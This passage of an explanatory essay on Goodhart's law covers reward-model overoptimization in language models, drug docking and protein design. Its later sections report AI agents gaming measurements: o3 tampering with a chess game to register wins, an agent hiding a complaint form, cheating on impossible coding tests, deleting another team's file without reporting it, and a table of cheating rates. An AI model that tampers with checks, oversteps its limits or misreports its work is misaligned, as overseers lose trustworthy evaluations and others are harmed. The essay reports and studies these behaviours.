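Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, optimized to some degree, gives a better result than acting in complete ignorance. The only condition is that the best policies available to an ignorant agent do not always turn out equally well.

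The limited agent starts from an even mix of those policies. It maximizes its expected proxy score, multiplied by a number that represents optimization pressure, minus its KL divergence from the starting mix. The penalty is infinite for any policy outside the mix, so the agent can only shift probability among policies that were already as good as possible given what is unknown. Like Taylor's quantilizer, it gains safety by giving up unfamiliar solutions. The theorem guarantees some improvement but doesn't give its size or a way to find the right amount of pressure.

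Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a different restriction, in which the robot must leave every feature outside the proxy unchanged. Any gain in a well-chosen proxy is then a gain in true value. In the two-feature example, a maximizer that starts at (3, 3) and must keep beauty at 3 would reach a true value of 6.58, just short of the best possible 6.64. This restriction is hard to apply in practice because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large number of features that nobody has listed for it.

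Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true value that a small increase in the feature adds per unit of budget used. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features, and the robot leaves the others alone, the robot shifts resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Under further assumptions about the shapes of the value and cost functions, they prove that this process leads to the best possible state.

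Neth objects that such a designer would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and looking for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving. Even that can be hard to judge when the harm appears late or has several possible causes, and the approach works only if the AI system lets people switch it off.

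Correcting the proxy along the way also reduces the information the designer has to supply. In Marklund and colleagues' toy case, the designer has to supply at least 17.5 billion bits because they must rank outcomes before anyone knows which are attainable. If the designer could find that out first, the minimum would fall to about 17.5 bits, because only one group of outcomes would need a safe outcome ranked at the top.

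## What happens when language models are selected or trained against the same score?

A developer can use a reward model for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, or for reinforcement learning, which changes it in many small steps that each make high-scoring answers more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used both methods with the same reward models and measured the effect on true value.

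### Two curves

Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons as proxies for the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

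With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well. R is its gain over the unoptimized model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

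The bell-curve model predicts only the α part of these formulas. In that model, raising the average proxy score by x standard deviations takes x²/2 nats, so the proxy score rises in proportion to d. True value also rises in proportion to d, but more slowly, and it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore link regressional Goodhart to α and think extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for β. The bell-curve model describes the early gains from both methods but not the later decline, which occurs even under best-of-n, where the language model never changes.

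Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

### Which method overoptimizes faster?

Best-of-n improves and overoptimizes faster than reinforcement learning per nat of KL divergence. According to the formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, while the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak.

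In practice, however, it is much easier to go too far with training than with best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 150 draws, losing the whole gain would take about 25 million draws. In the training runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the formula holds that far, a run would lose its whole gain after only 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak gold score.

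Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because a model can change in ways that affect neither score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first raised the gold score less for the same rise in the proxy score, but its gold score peaked higher. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

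Training can also reach results that sampling can't match in practice. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model that draws pictures by writing code. By extrapolation, best-of-n from an early version of the model would need one million to 100 million samples to match the later versions. Earlier work on math problems put the figure at 100 to 1,000 samples, so the advantage of training varies greatly between tasks.

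Testing a reward model on ordinary answers is also less informative if the developer plans to use it for training rather than selection. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model works for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the training setup.

Overoptimization can also happen without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

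### What a synthetic gold standard leaves uncertain

One question in Gao and colleagues' experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 draws was "A sponge", which is correct and which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 draws was a description of a pothole, a wrong answer that the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

The experiment measures the proxy's error against the gold model, not against what people want. If both models overrate the same answers, the gold score rises with the proxy score and the experiment misses the error. This probably happens to some extent, because both were GPT-3-style models and the proxy was trained on the gold model's choices. True value might therefore peak before the gold score does. The gold model's scores could also become unreliable for very unusual answers, which could bias the results in either direction.

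*AlpacaFarm* (2023) found the same rise and fall with human annotators, so it is not just an artifact of using a model as the judge. Its simulated annotators reproduced the pattern only after the researchers made their judgments more varied and noisy, which suggests that inconsistent human labels make overoptimization worse. Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause, though, since Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern using labels with no added noise.

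The language models in the 2022 experiment were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Finding the peak

According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf and colleagues, true value can follow four patterns as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

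A developer with true scores for a sample of answers can calculate the best n in advance. Another option is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers more weight. To test it, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true value among the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning also prevented the decline in true value in a more realistic test that used small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was to ignore it.

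Whether ordinary best-of-n needs replacing depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that earlier work overstated the weaknesses of best-of-n by judging it on average reward. In many applications, how often the chosen answer beats an alternative matters more.

Khalaf and colleagues also show that selection and training are closely related in theory. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally produces a *tilted* distribution, in which each output's base probability is multiplied by e^(λ × score) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimization. If scores are expressed as percentiles, best-of-n with a randomly varying n comes within 0.007 nats of this ideal. The large difference in KL divergence that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come mostly from real training departing from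 the ideal.

### How much optimization can the data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on the possible gain in true value when the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, applies because shifting a bell curve's average increases its KL divergence from the original curve. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. In this model the data provide no information about any other answer, so a system can do no better than pick the best of those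 relevant answers.

The second limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and at most 5.2 with 300,000. Allowing a KL divergence above log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score each proxy could produce grew with √(log M), as predicted, and this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit about equally well.

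They conclude that optimizing a reward is much like using noisy comparisons to choose among independent draws from a bell curve, which is close to Lewis's original picture. But their experiments used only a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per prompt from an unchanged model. They represented reinforcement learning by reweighting those same answers, which in theory is nearly equivalent to selection. They leave actual training, which could produce answers outside the pool, to future work.

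### Training a model to sound like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a deliberately bad proxy. The proxy rewarded citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, regardless of whether the answer was right. In each step, the model wrote eight responses to a question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

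Over about 15,000 responses, the average proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7. True reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed near zero. The results on 320 test questions show a collapse that isn't visible in the true reward.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 |
| After training | 7% | 4% | 89% | 0.03 |

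The model guessed at about chance level before training, so its right and wrong answers nearly canceled out. Afterward it rarely answered, which also gave an average score near zero.

The model was instructed to put its answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250, leaving little or no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and they did only one training run. The model still answered roughly 35 questions and got 66% of them right, compared with 56% before, but 35 questions are too few to show whether its legal reasoning changed.

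Best-of-n could have failed in the same way, because the untrained model already left out the answer in 10% of its responses. If the proxy always preferred those responses, best-of-22 would have returned one about 90% of the time. After training, though, the model needed only one draw to fail this way.

### Five outputs

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the methods exactly, in a model with only five possible outputs.

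| Output | Base probability | True value | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first proxy's scores are nearly accurate for the three common outputs but far too high for the two rare ones. Wahi represents flexible optimization, such as training, by tilting the base distribution. He increases λ to 20 for tilting and n to 4,096 for best-of-n. The table also includes λ = 50 to show the effect of further tilting.

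| Method | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Tilting, λ = 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Tilting, λ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Tilting, λ = 50 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Best of 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Best of 50 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Best of 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both methods first favor c, the best output, and then shift toward d and e. In Wahi's comparison, best-of-n ends much worse than tilting, at 0.10 versus 0.40, but only because he pushes it further. With 4,096 draws, at least one is almost certain to be e, which best-of-n then selects. Tilting at λ = 20 still picks c about a fifth of the time, but with a large enough λ it would also pick e almost every time. Best-of-50 matches tilting at λ = 20 in proxy score and true value, and both are about 2.7 nats from the base.

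The second proxy overrates the most common output, *a*, so both methods lower true value from the start. With only two draws, it falls from 0.31 to 0.18. Picking *a* every time would move the distribution only 0.69 nats from the base distribution, so a strict limit on KL divergence offers little protection against this error.

Wahi uses a separate example to show that moving farther from the base doesn't always mean more exploitation. Three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the proxy scores the second 1 and the others 0, so it overstates true value by 0.33 on average. One method changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a move of 0.28 nats. This makes the overrated output less likely and lowers the average overstatement to 0.15. Another method changes the original probabilities to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a move of only 0.013 nats, but raises the average overstatement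 to 0.40.

Distance still limits how much the overstatement can grow. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width W, a move of K nats can increase the average overstatement by at most W√(K/2). For the second method the limit is 0.08, and the actual increase is 0.07. But the limit is only the worst case for a given distance, so we can't use it to tell which of two methods will do more harm.

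### A correlation that breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, the way a system or person behaves before optimization. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy makes true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

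In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help manage highway traffic to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a sensible proxy, since faster traffic usually means shorter trips when people drive normally. A system trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely, but the cars behind the blockage hardly moved. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on their driving did not reveal the problem.

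Under this definition, Wahi's first proxy can be hacked. Its correlation with true value is 0.93 in the base distribution, but the output it scores highest has a lower true value than the base average. His second score has a correlation of −0.43, so it isn't a proxy in this sense. The lawyer-style score probably wasn't one either, since its correlation with correctness stayed near zero during training. The definition also doesn't count every decline as hacking. Best-of-50 with Wahi's first proxy is well past the peak, but its true value of 0.40 is still above the base average of 0.31.

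Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings, including a simple game in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the language model setting, the true reward came from a large reward model and the proxy from a small one. In every setting, the proxy correlated with true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint made true reward fall. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

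| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, best penalty tested | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
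| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

The researchers found that the "true" reward could also be hacked with enough optimization, so they did not train the language model on it. They also reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can measure only the proxy could not identify that strength.

The usual penalty compares the actions the new and base policies take in each situation. In the glucose setting, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is almost the same as the base policy by this measure, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The best penalties in the first four settings compare how often each policy reaches each situation. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

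Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The penalty for making a rare output vastly more likely is therefore much larger. The change gave a slightly better result for the language model.

They prove that χ² and the correlation r under the base policy together guarantee a minimum gain in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it is:

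true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If the proxy scores follow a bell curve and their correlation with true value is 0.8, best-of-5 raises true value by at least 0.45 standard deviations, however the proxy's errors are distributed. If true value also followed the bell-curve model, the expected gain would be 0.93 standard deviations. With 22 or more draws, this correlation alone no longer guarantees any improvement.

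## What happens in drug and protein design, where the laboratory settles the matter?

In the language model experiments, researchers often had to use a large reward model as a substitute for true value. Drug and protein designers can measure true value directly. They choose a molecule by a computed score, then make it and test whether it works. Some choose from existing lists and others construct new designs, so there are laboratory results for both kinds of optimization.

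### Picking from a billion molecules

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein. A *docking* program predicts which molecules will bind. It places each molecule in a pocket of the protein, tries many positions and shapes, and scores each one by estimating the forces between the molecule and the protein and the energy needed to remove the surrounding water. The molecule's best score is a proxy for how tightly it would bind.

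Chemists can dock far more molecules than they can test. Since 2016, the number readily available has grown from about 3.5 million in stock to more than 29 billion, most of which suppliers would make only to order. These libraries are fixed populations because they contain whatever molecules the suppliers' ingredients can produce, regardless of their docking scores.

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins and compared random subsets of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in library size improved the scores of the top 5,000 molecules by a similar amount, with no sign of leveling off. The single best score improved faster, because the molecules at the very top had features that the program scored wrongly, such as a strained shape that the molecule would rarely adopt or a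 hydrogen atom in the wrong place. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one protein, the σ2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 had a misplaced hydrogen. Beyond the top 100,000, such false hits almost disappeared.

Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 gets a falsely excellent score, and that chemists can test only 100 molecules. A library of a million contains ten false hits, which use up a tenth of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, more than enough to use up all 100. The rare glitch in the earlier bell-curve example had the same effect.

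These errors are hard to fix in advance because they are too rare to show up in the trial runs chemists do before a large screen, and they differ from protein to protein. Lyu and colleagues suggest spreading the tests over a wide range of high ranks: 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to the millionth. In their simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of false hits from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Testing lower-ranked molecules sacrifices little in score, because the top million out of a billion may have nearly the same score. Taylor's quantilizer also picks from a broad band near the top instead of taking the maximum. Spreading the tests doesn't help with ordinary scoring errors, which occur at every rank.

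A second scoring method can catch false hits if its flaws differ from the first's. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tried this on AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics. The researchers chose 128 high-scoring molecules for testing, 39 of which the second method had flagged as probable false hits. None of those 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 51 of the other 89 did. But when the method was checked against earlier screens of nine proteins, it wrongly flagged one potent molecule for each of three proteins, according to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024).

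### Did larger libraries help?

False hits could in principle cancel out the benefit of a larger library. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) examined this by docking 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, testing 1,521 of them, and comparing the results with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, from which chemists had tested 44. The hit rate rose from 11.4% in the earlier screen to 22.4% in the larger one, and the best inhibitors were more potent. These percentages, from the essay *Virtual screening. Validated*, count any molecule with an inhibition constant up to 400 micromolar. That is a lenient standard, since good drugs usually work at concentrations thousands of times lower.

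The smaller screen had only five hits, and chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly one time in ten. The evidence is stronger when the comparison uses equal numbers of molecules, since 47.7% of 44 molecules picked from the larger screen were hits. But the chemists selected molecules somewhat differently in the two screens. Within the larger screen, hit rates rose steadily with docking score, so the score was still informative near the top.

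The trend continued with an even larger library. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched 13.2 billion molecules for AmpC inhibitors, docking only the 360 million that would carry a negative charge, as nearly all known inhibitors do. Of the 241 molecules they tested, 106 (44%) were hits by the lenient standard. Some of that improvement comes from stricter selection, because all 241 ranked in the top one in 250,000, while most of the molecules tested from the 1.7 billion were only in the top 1%. In a fairer comparison of 187 high-scoring molecules from each library, 27 from the larger library and 11 from the smaller one had inhibition constants below 13 micromolar. By what must be a stricter standard than 400 micromolar, they put the hit rates for the three libraries at 2%, 25% and 37%. In their experience,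 a cutoff at about the top one in 100,000 gives the highest hit rates, and false hits start to appear among the top one in a million.

A larger library doesn't always raise the hit rate. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) found 6 hits among 34 molecules from a library of 7 million and 49 among 290 from a library of 2.6 billion, about 17% each time. But the best molecule from the larger library bound at least 14 times as tightly. The two screens used different structures of the receptor, so library size may not explain the whole difference.

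As in Lewis's model, larger pools have generally produced better winners. But the chemists usually filtered out molecules with known problems first and then inspected the remaining candidates by eye, rather than simply taking the top scorers.

### Searching for sequences that a predictor likes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and their sequence determines how the chain folds. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded structure from the sequence and estimates how reliable each prediction is. Protein designers use it to create new proteins through a method called *hallucination*. They start with a random sequence, make a small change, run AlphaFold2 again and usually keep the change if it raises the network's confidence that the sequence folds into a well-defined structure. A chain of only 65 amino acids has more than 10⁸⁴ possible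 sequences, far too many to sample.

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this method to design symmetric clusters made of several copies of one chain. The search typically settled on a structure within a few hundred steps. They then had bacteria produce 150 designs with confident AlphaFold2 predictions. Almost none yielded much soluble protein, and none of the few that did had both the right number of copies and signs of the intended structure. They suspected that the search had overfitted to AlphaFold2 and produced adversarial sequences, much like the unrecognizable images that classifiers label with high confidence.

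They repaired the designs with ProteinMPNN, a network that does the reverse of AlphaFold2. It takes a backbone, the path of the chain through space, and proposes a sequence that should fold into it. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, trained it on experimentally determined structures. They found that randomly shifting the atoms' positions slightly during training made its sequences encode the overall shape more reliably, probably because the network could no longer rely on fine details.

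Wicky and colleagues kept the hallucinated backbones, discarded the sequences and generated new ones with ProteinMPNN. Of 96 new designs, 71 produced plenty of soluble protein (Dauparas and colleagues count 73), 50 were about the right size, and at least 21 had the right number of copies by a stricter measurement. The median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per liter of bacterial culture. Crystal structures of seven designs typically matched the computer models to within 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The original search had therefore found workable shapes but poor sequences for them.

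AlphaFold2 remained useful as a filter. ProteinMPNN generated 24 to 48 sequences for each backbone, and the researchers used AlphaFold2 to check whether the sequences would assemble as intended. Choosing among a few dozen candidates from another source left much less room for overfitting than searching for hundreds of steps to improve the same score. A second structure predictor could also have exposed the problem before any laboratory work, because it confidently predicted the structures of almost all of ProteinMPNN's sequences but failed to do so for most of the original ones.

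### BindCraft

Many protein designers want a *binder*, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block an allergen. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) introduced BindCraft, a tool that searches directly against AlphaFold2 and combines the search with checks.

McMahon (2026) describes how the tool works in a lecture, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*. The search starts from a random sequence and runs for about 140 steps. At first, each position in the chain is a blend of amino acids, which lets the search follow gradients. Later steps force each position to a single amino acid. A version of ProteinMPNN trained for solubility then rewrites everything except the part that touches the target. A version of AlphaFold2 checks the result; according to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for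 de novo protein design*, this version was not trained on complexes of several proteins. Further filters reject designs with, for example, too few hydrogen bonds to the target or a surface that repels water too strongly. Hundreds of searches produce thousands of sequences, and researchers select the best 10 or 20.

Between 10% and 100% of BindCraft's designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target, with an average of 46%. McMahon gives a success rate of 0.1% to 10% for RFdiffusion, a leading method from 2023, and *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* gives rates generally below 1% for earlier physics-based methods. These rates come from different targets, so they show only roughly how much the methods improved. BindCraft keeps the contact region its search produced, so its results show that searching against a learned score can yield working designs. The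 success rates can't show how much of the success is due to the search and how much to the rewriting and filtering.

Other results depend just as much on the task. *Latent-X* (2025) reports that a newer method succeeded with 10% to 64% of small protein binders and 91% to 100% of macrocycles, which are ring-shaped molecules. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, other researchers used BindCraft to design short peptides. They found good binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, but none that detectably bound at the PD-1/PD-L1 interface. BindCraft had earlier designed larger proteins that bound strongly to PD-1. Anthropic compared filters on a collection of 3,532 binder designs, of which experiments had confirmed only 391, or 11%. The best filter combined the scores of two structure predictors.

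### Keeping the search where its model is reliable

The repairs above came after the search. Designers can also restrict the search itself. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, start with two models: one estimates how likely a design is to meet the goal, and the other, trained on known designs, estimates how typical it is of them. Their method aims to sample designs with probability

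P(design | success) ∝ P(design) × P(success | design)

where the first factor on the right comes from the model of known designs. Suppose that design A has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under that model and a predicted 50% chance of success, while design B has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a predicted 99% chance. A's product is about 5 × 10³⁰ times as large, so the method practically never returns B. If B's high prediction is an error, as is likely so far from the data, the error does no damage.

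Designs that meet an ambitious goal are too rare to find by plain sampling, so the method works in rounds, much as a breeder does. In each round, it draws designs, gives more weight to those likely to meet an easier version of the goal, retrains the sampling model on them and then raises the goal. It also gives less weight to designs that the sampling model now produces more often than the model of known designs would. Without this correction, the rounds could drift toward designs the predictor overrates. Brookes and Listgarten (2018) had argued the opposite a year earlier in *Design by adaptive sampling*, saying that keeping a search close to its starting data may restrict it unnecessarily. Their argument is good when the predictor is reliable everywhere, but learned predictors usually aren't.

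If the predictor is always certain whether a design meets the goal, the formula describes a quantilizer whose base distribution is the model of known designs. The quantilizer's limit therefore applies, and it protects less as the goal becomes more ambitious. If only one in a trillion designs drawn from the model seems to meet the goal, a flawed design can become up to a trillion times as likely as it was under the model.

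The other approach is the cautious training of Trabucco and colleagues, which changes the predictor instead. It minimizes the usual prediction error on recorded designs plus an extra term:

α × (average prediction for designs that a search reaches − average prediction for recorded designs)

Suppose the recorded designs have an average performance of 5, which the network predicts correctly, but the search reaches designs with an average prediction of 30. The extra term is then 25α. Training can shrink it with little effect on the ordinary error by lowering the predictions for the designs the search found, because no recorded measurement contradicts the lower values. Changing the predictions for the recorded designs would increase the ordinary error. A larger α makes the network more pessimistic about unfamiliar designs.

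Neither group made its new designs in a laboratory. They took the true values mostly from simulations and other learned models, so the evidence for both methods is weaker than the evidence for ProteinMPNN or BindCraft.

Strictly preferring familiar designs would also have excluded some of the best results in protein design. Wicky and colleagues' designs include rings 10 nanometers across that are unlike any known protein assembly, and electron microscopy confirmed the structures of three of them. ProteinMPNN made the sequences realistic without requiring the overall shape to be familiar.

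### What carries over to AI objectives

An AI developer can copy most of these precautions, such as using a score to filter finished candidates instead of searching against it, or checking the winners with a second model that has different flaws. The success rates don't carry over as easily, because a protein designer needs only one design that works. If each design has a 46% chance of working, five designs have a 95% chance of including at least one success, and the failures are just useless protein. If an AI system takes five actions, each with a 46% chance of being acceptable, there is only a 2% chance that all five are. Protein designers can therefore tolerate a score that is wrong about most of its top choices.

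Failures in drug and protein design are also easy to see. When almost none of the 150 hallucinated proteins dissolved, Wicky and colleagues knew that AlphaFold2's confidence had misled them, and they could measure whether the repair worked. AI developers have a similar test for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For advice or long reports, the only test is often the judgment of another person or model, which may share the proxy's errors.

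Even laboratory tests are proxies for what drug designers want. In Rachman and colleagues' screen of 7 million molecules, eight of the 34 they tested passed the first test for binding to the target receptor. Two of these had merely clumped into particles that interfere with such tests, and the researchers could not measure any effect of the other six on the receptor's activity. Chemists catch such problems with further tests, first in cells and animals and eventually in patients, where failures are expensive.

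## What changes when the optimizer can act on the measurement itself?

The candidates in any fixed population don't react to being measured or interfere with the measurement. A molecule, for example, binds to a protein equally well whether or not a chemist is observing it, and it can't alter the equipment. But an AI agent working on a computer may be able to read the instructions for its own test, infer how the developer will grade it, and change files that the grading depends on.

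### Three ways to get a false high score

A blind search finds a scorer's errors using only the scores it gets back. The evolutionary search that produced meaningless images that scored 99.99% confidence worked this way, and it needed many trials.

A system that models its evaluator can find high-scoring outputs in far fewer trials. Suppose a grader reads only the summary of a long report, and one ordinary report in 10,000 has a summary that claims far more than the report supports. Best-of-10 sampling returns such a report at most once in a thousand uses. A system that has learned how graders work could write one on every attempt. Best-of-n sampling would still raise the probability of a misleading report by at most a factor of n, but that limit would no longer protect anyone because the system's ordinary output would already be misleading.

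An agent can also change the measurement. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won by playing, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and sometimes won that way. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. A recorded win against Stockfish is normally excellent evidence of chess skill, because a player who can only move pieces has no other way to get one. But o3 could also alter the stored position, so its wins were not evidence of chess skill.

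A system trained only to score well could model its evaluator and change the measurement without being hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial Goodhart, by contrast, involves an agent with goals of its own.

### No way to reset

David Manheim's rocket example also shows why acting in the world adds causal failures. In a simulation, if one design explodes, the next is unaffected. A guidance system in flight can test a state only by steering the rocket there, and doing so may change the conditions that made the proxy informative. If nobody expected the change, the system keeps steering by a model that no longer describes its situation, and it can't start over.

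Suppose a company has an agent handle customer service and judges it by the number of complaints. The agent moves the complaint form to a page that few people find, and complaints fall by half. The company has lost its best source of information about whether the service is improving, so later decisions based on the count are worse. Restoring the form doesn't fully undo the damage, because some customers have already left.

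Selection can also change what it samples. In Manheim's example, a program tests so many real rockets that the debris in orbit endangers later tests. He also considered systems that only answer questions. If people rely on the answers, the consequences can be as irreversible as if the system had acted itself, even though these systems are supposed to be safer because they take no actions.

A commenter replying to Manheim proposed applying Goodhart's law only to selection, because something like a missile has no explicit score to compare with its true goal, and an observer has to guess what it is "trying" to do. The commenter later retreated from this position. Reinforcement learning is a clear exception, since the system does receive an explicit score. If an agent gains control of that score, the score no longer depends on how well the agent does the task, a failure known as *wireheading*.

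### How often do agents cheat on tests?

AI companies and independent evaluators now measure how often agents pass tests without doing the task. Anthropic included such measurements in its May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. One set of measurements used impossible coding tasks, whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. Anthropic later corrected its published figures for these tasks.

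The widest comparison so far comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026) describes the test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

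The table combines Gray Swan's own pages with further results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
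| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
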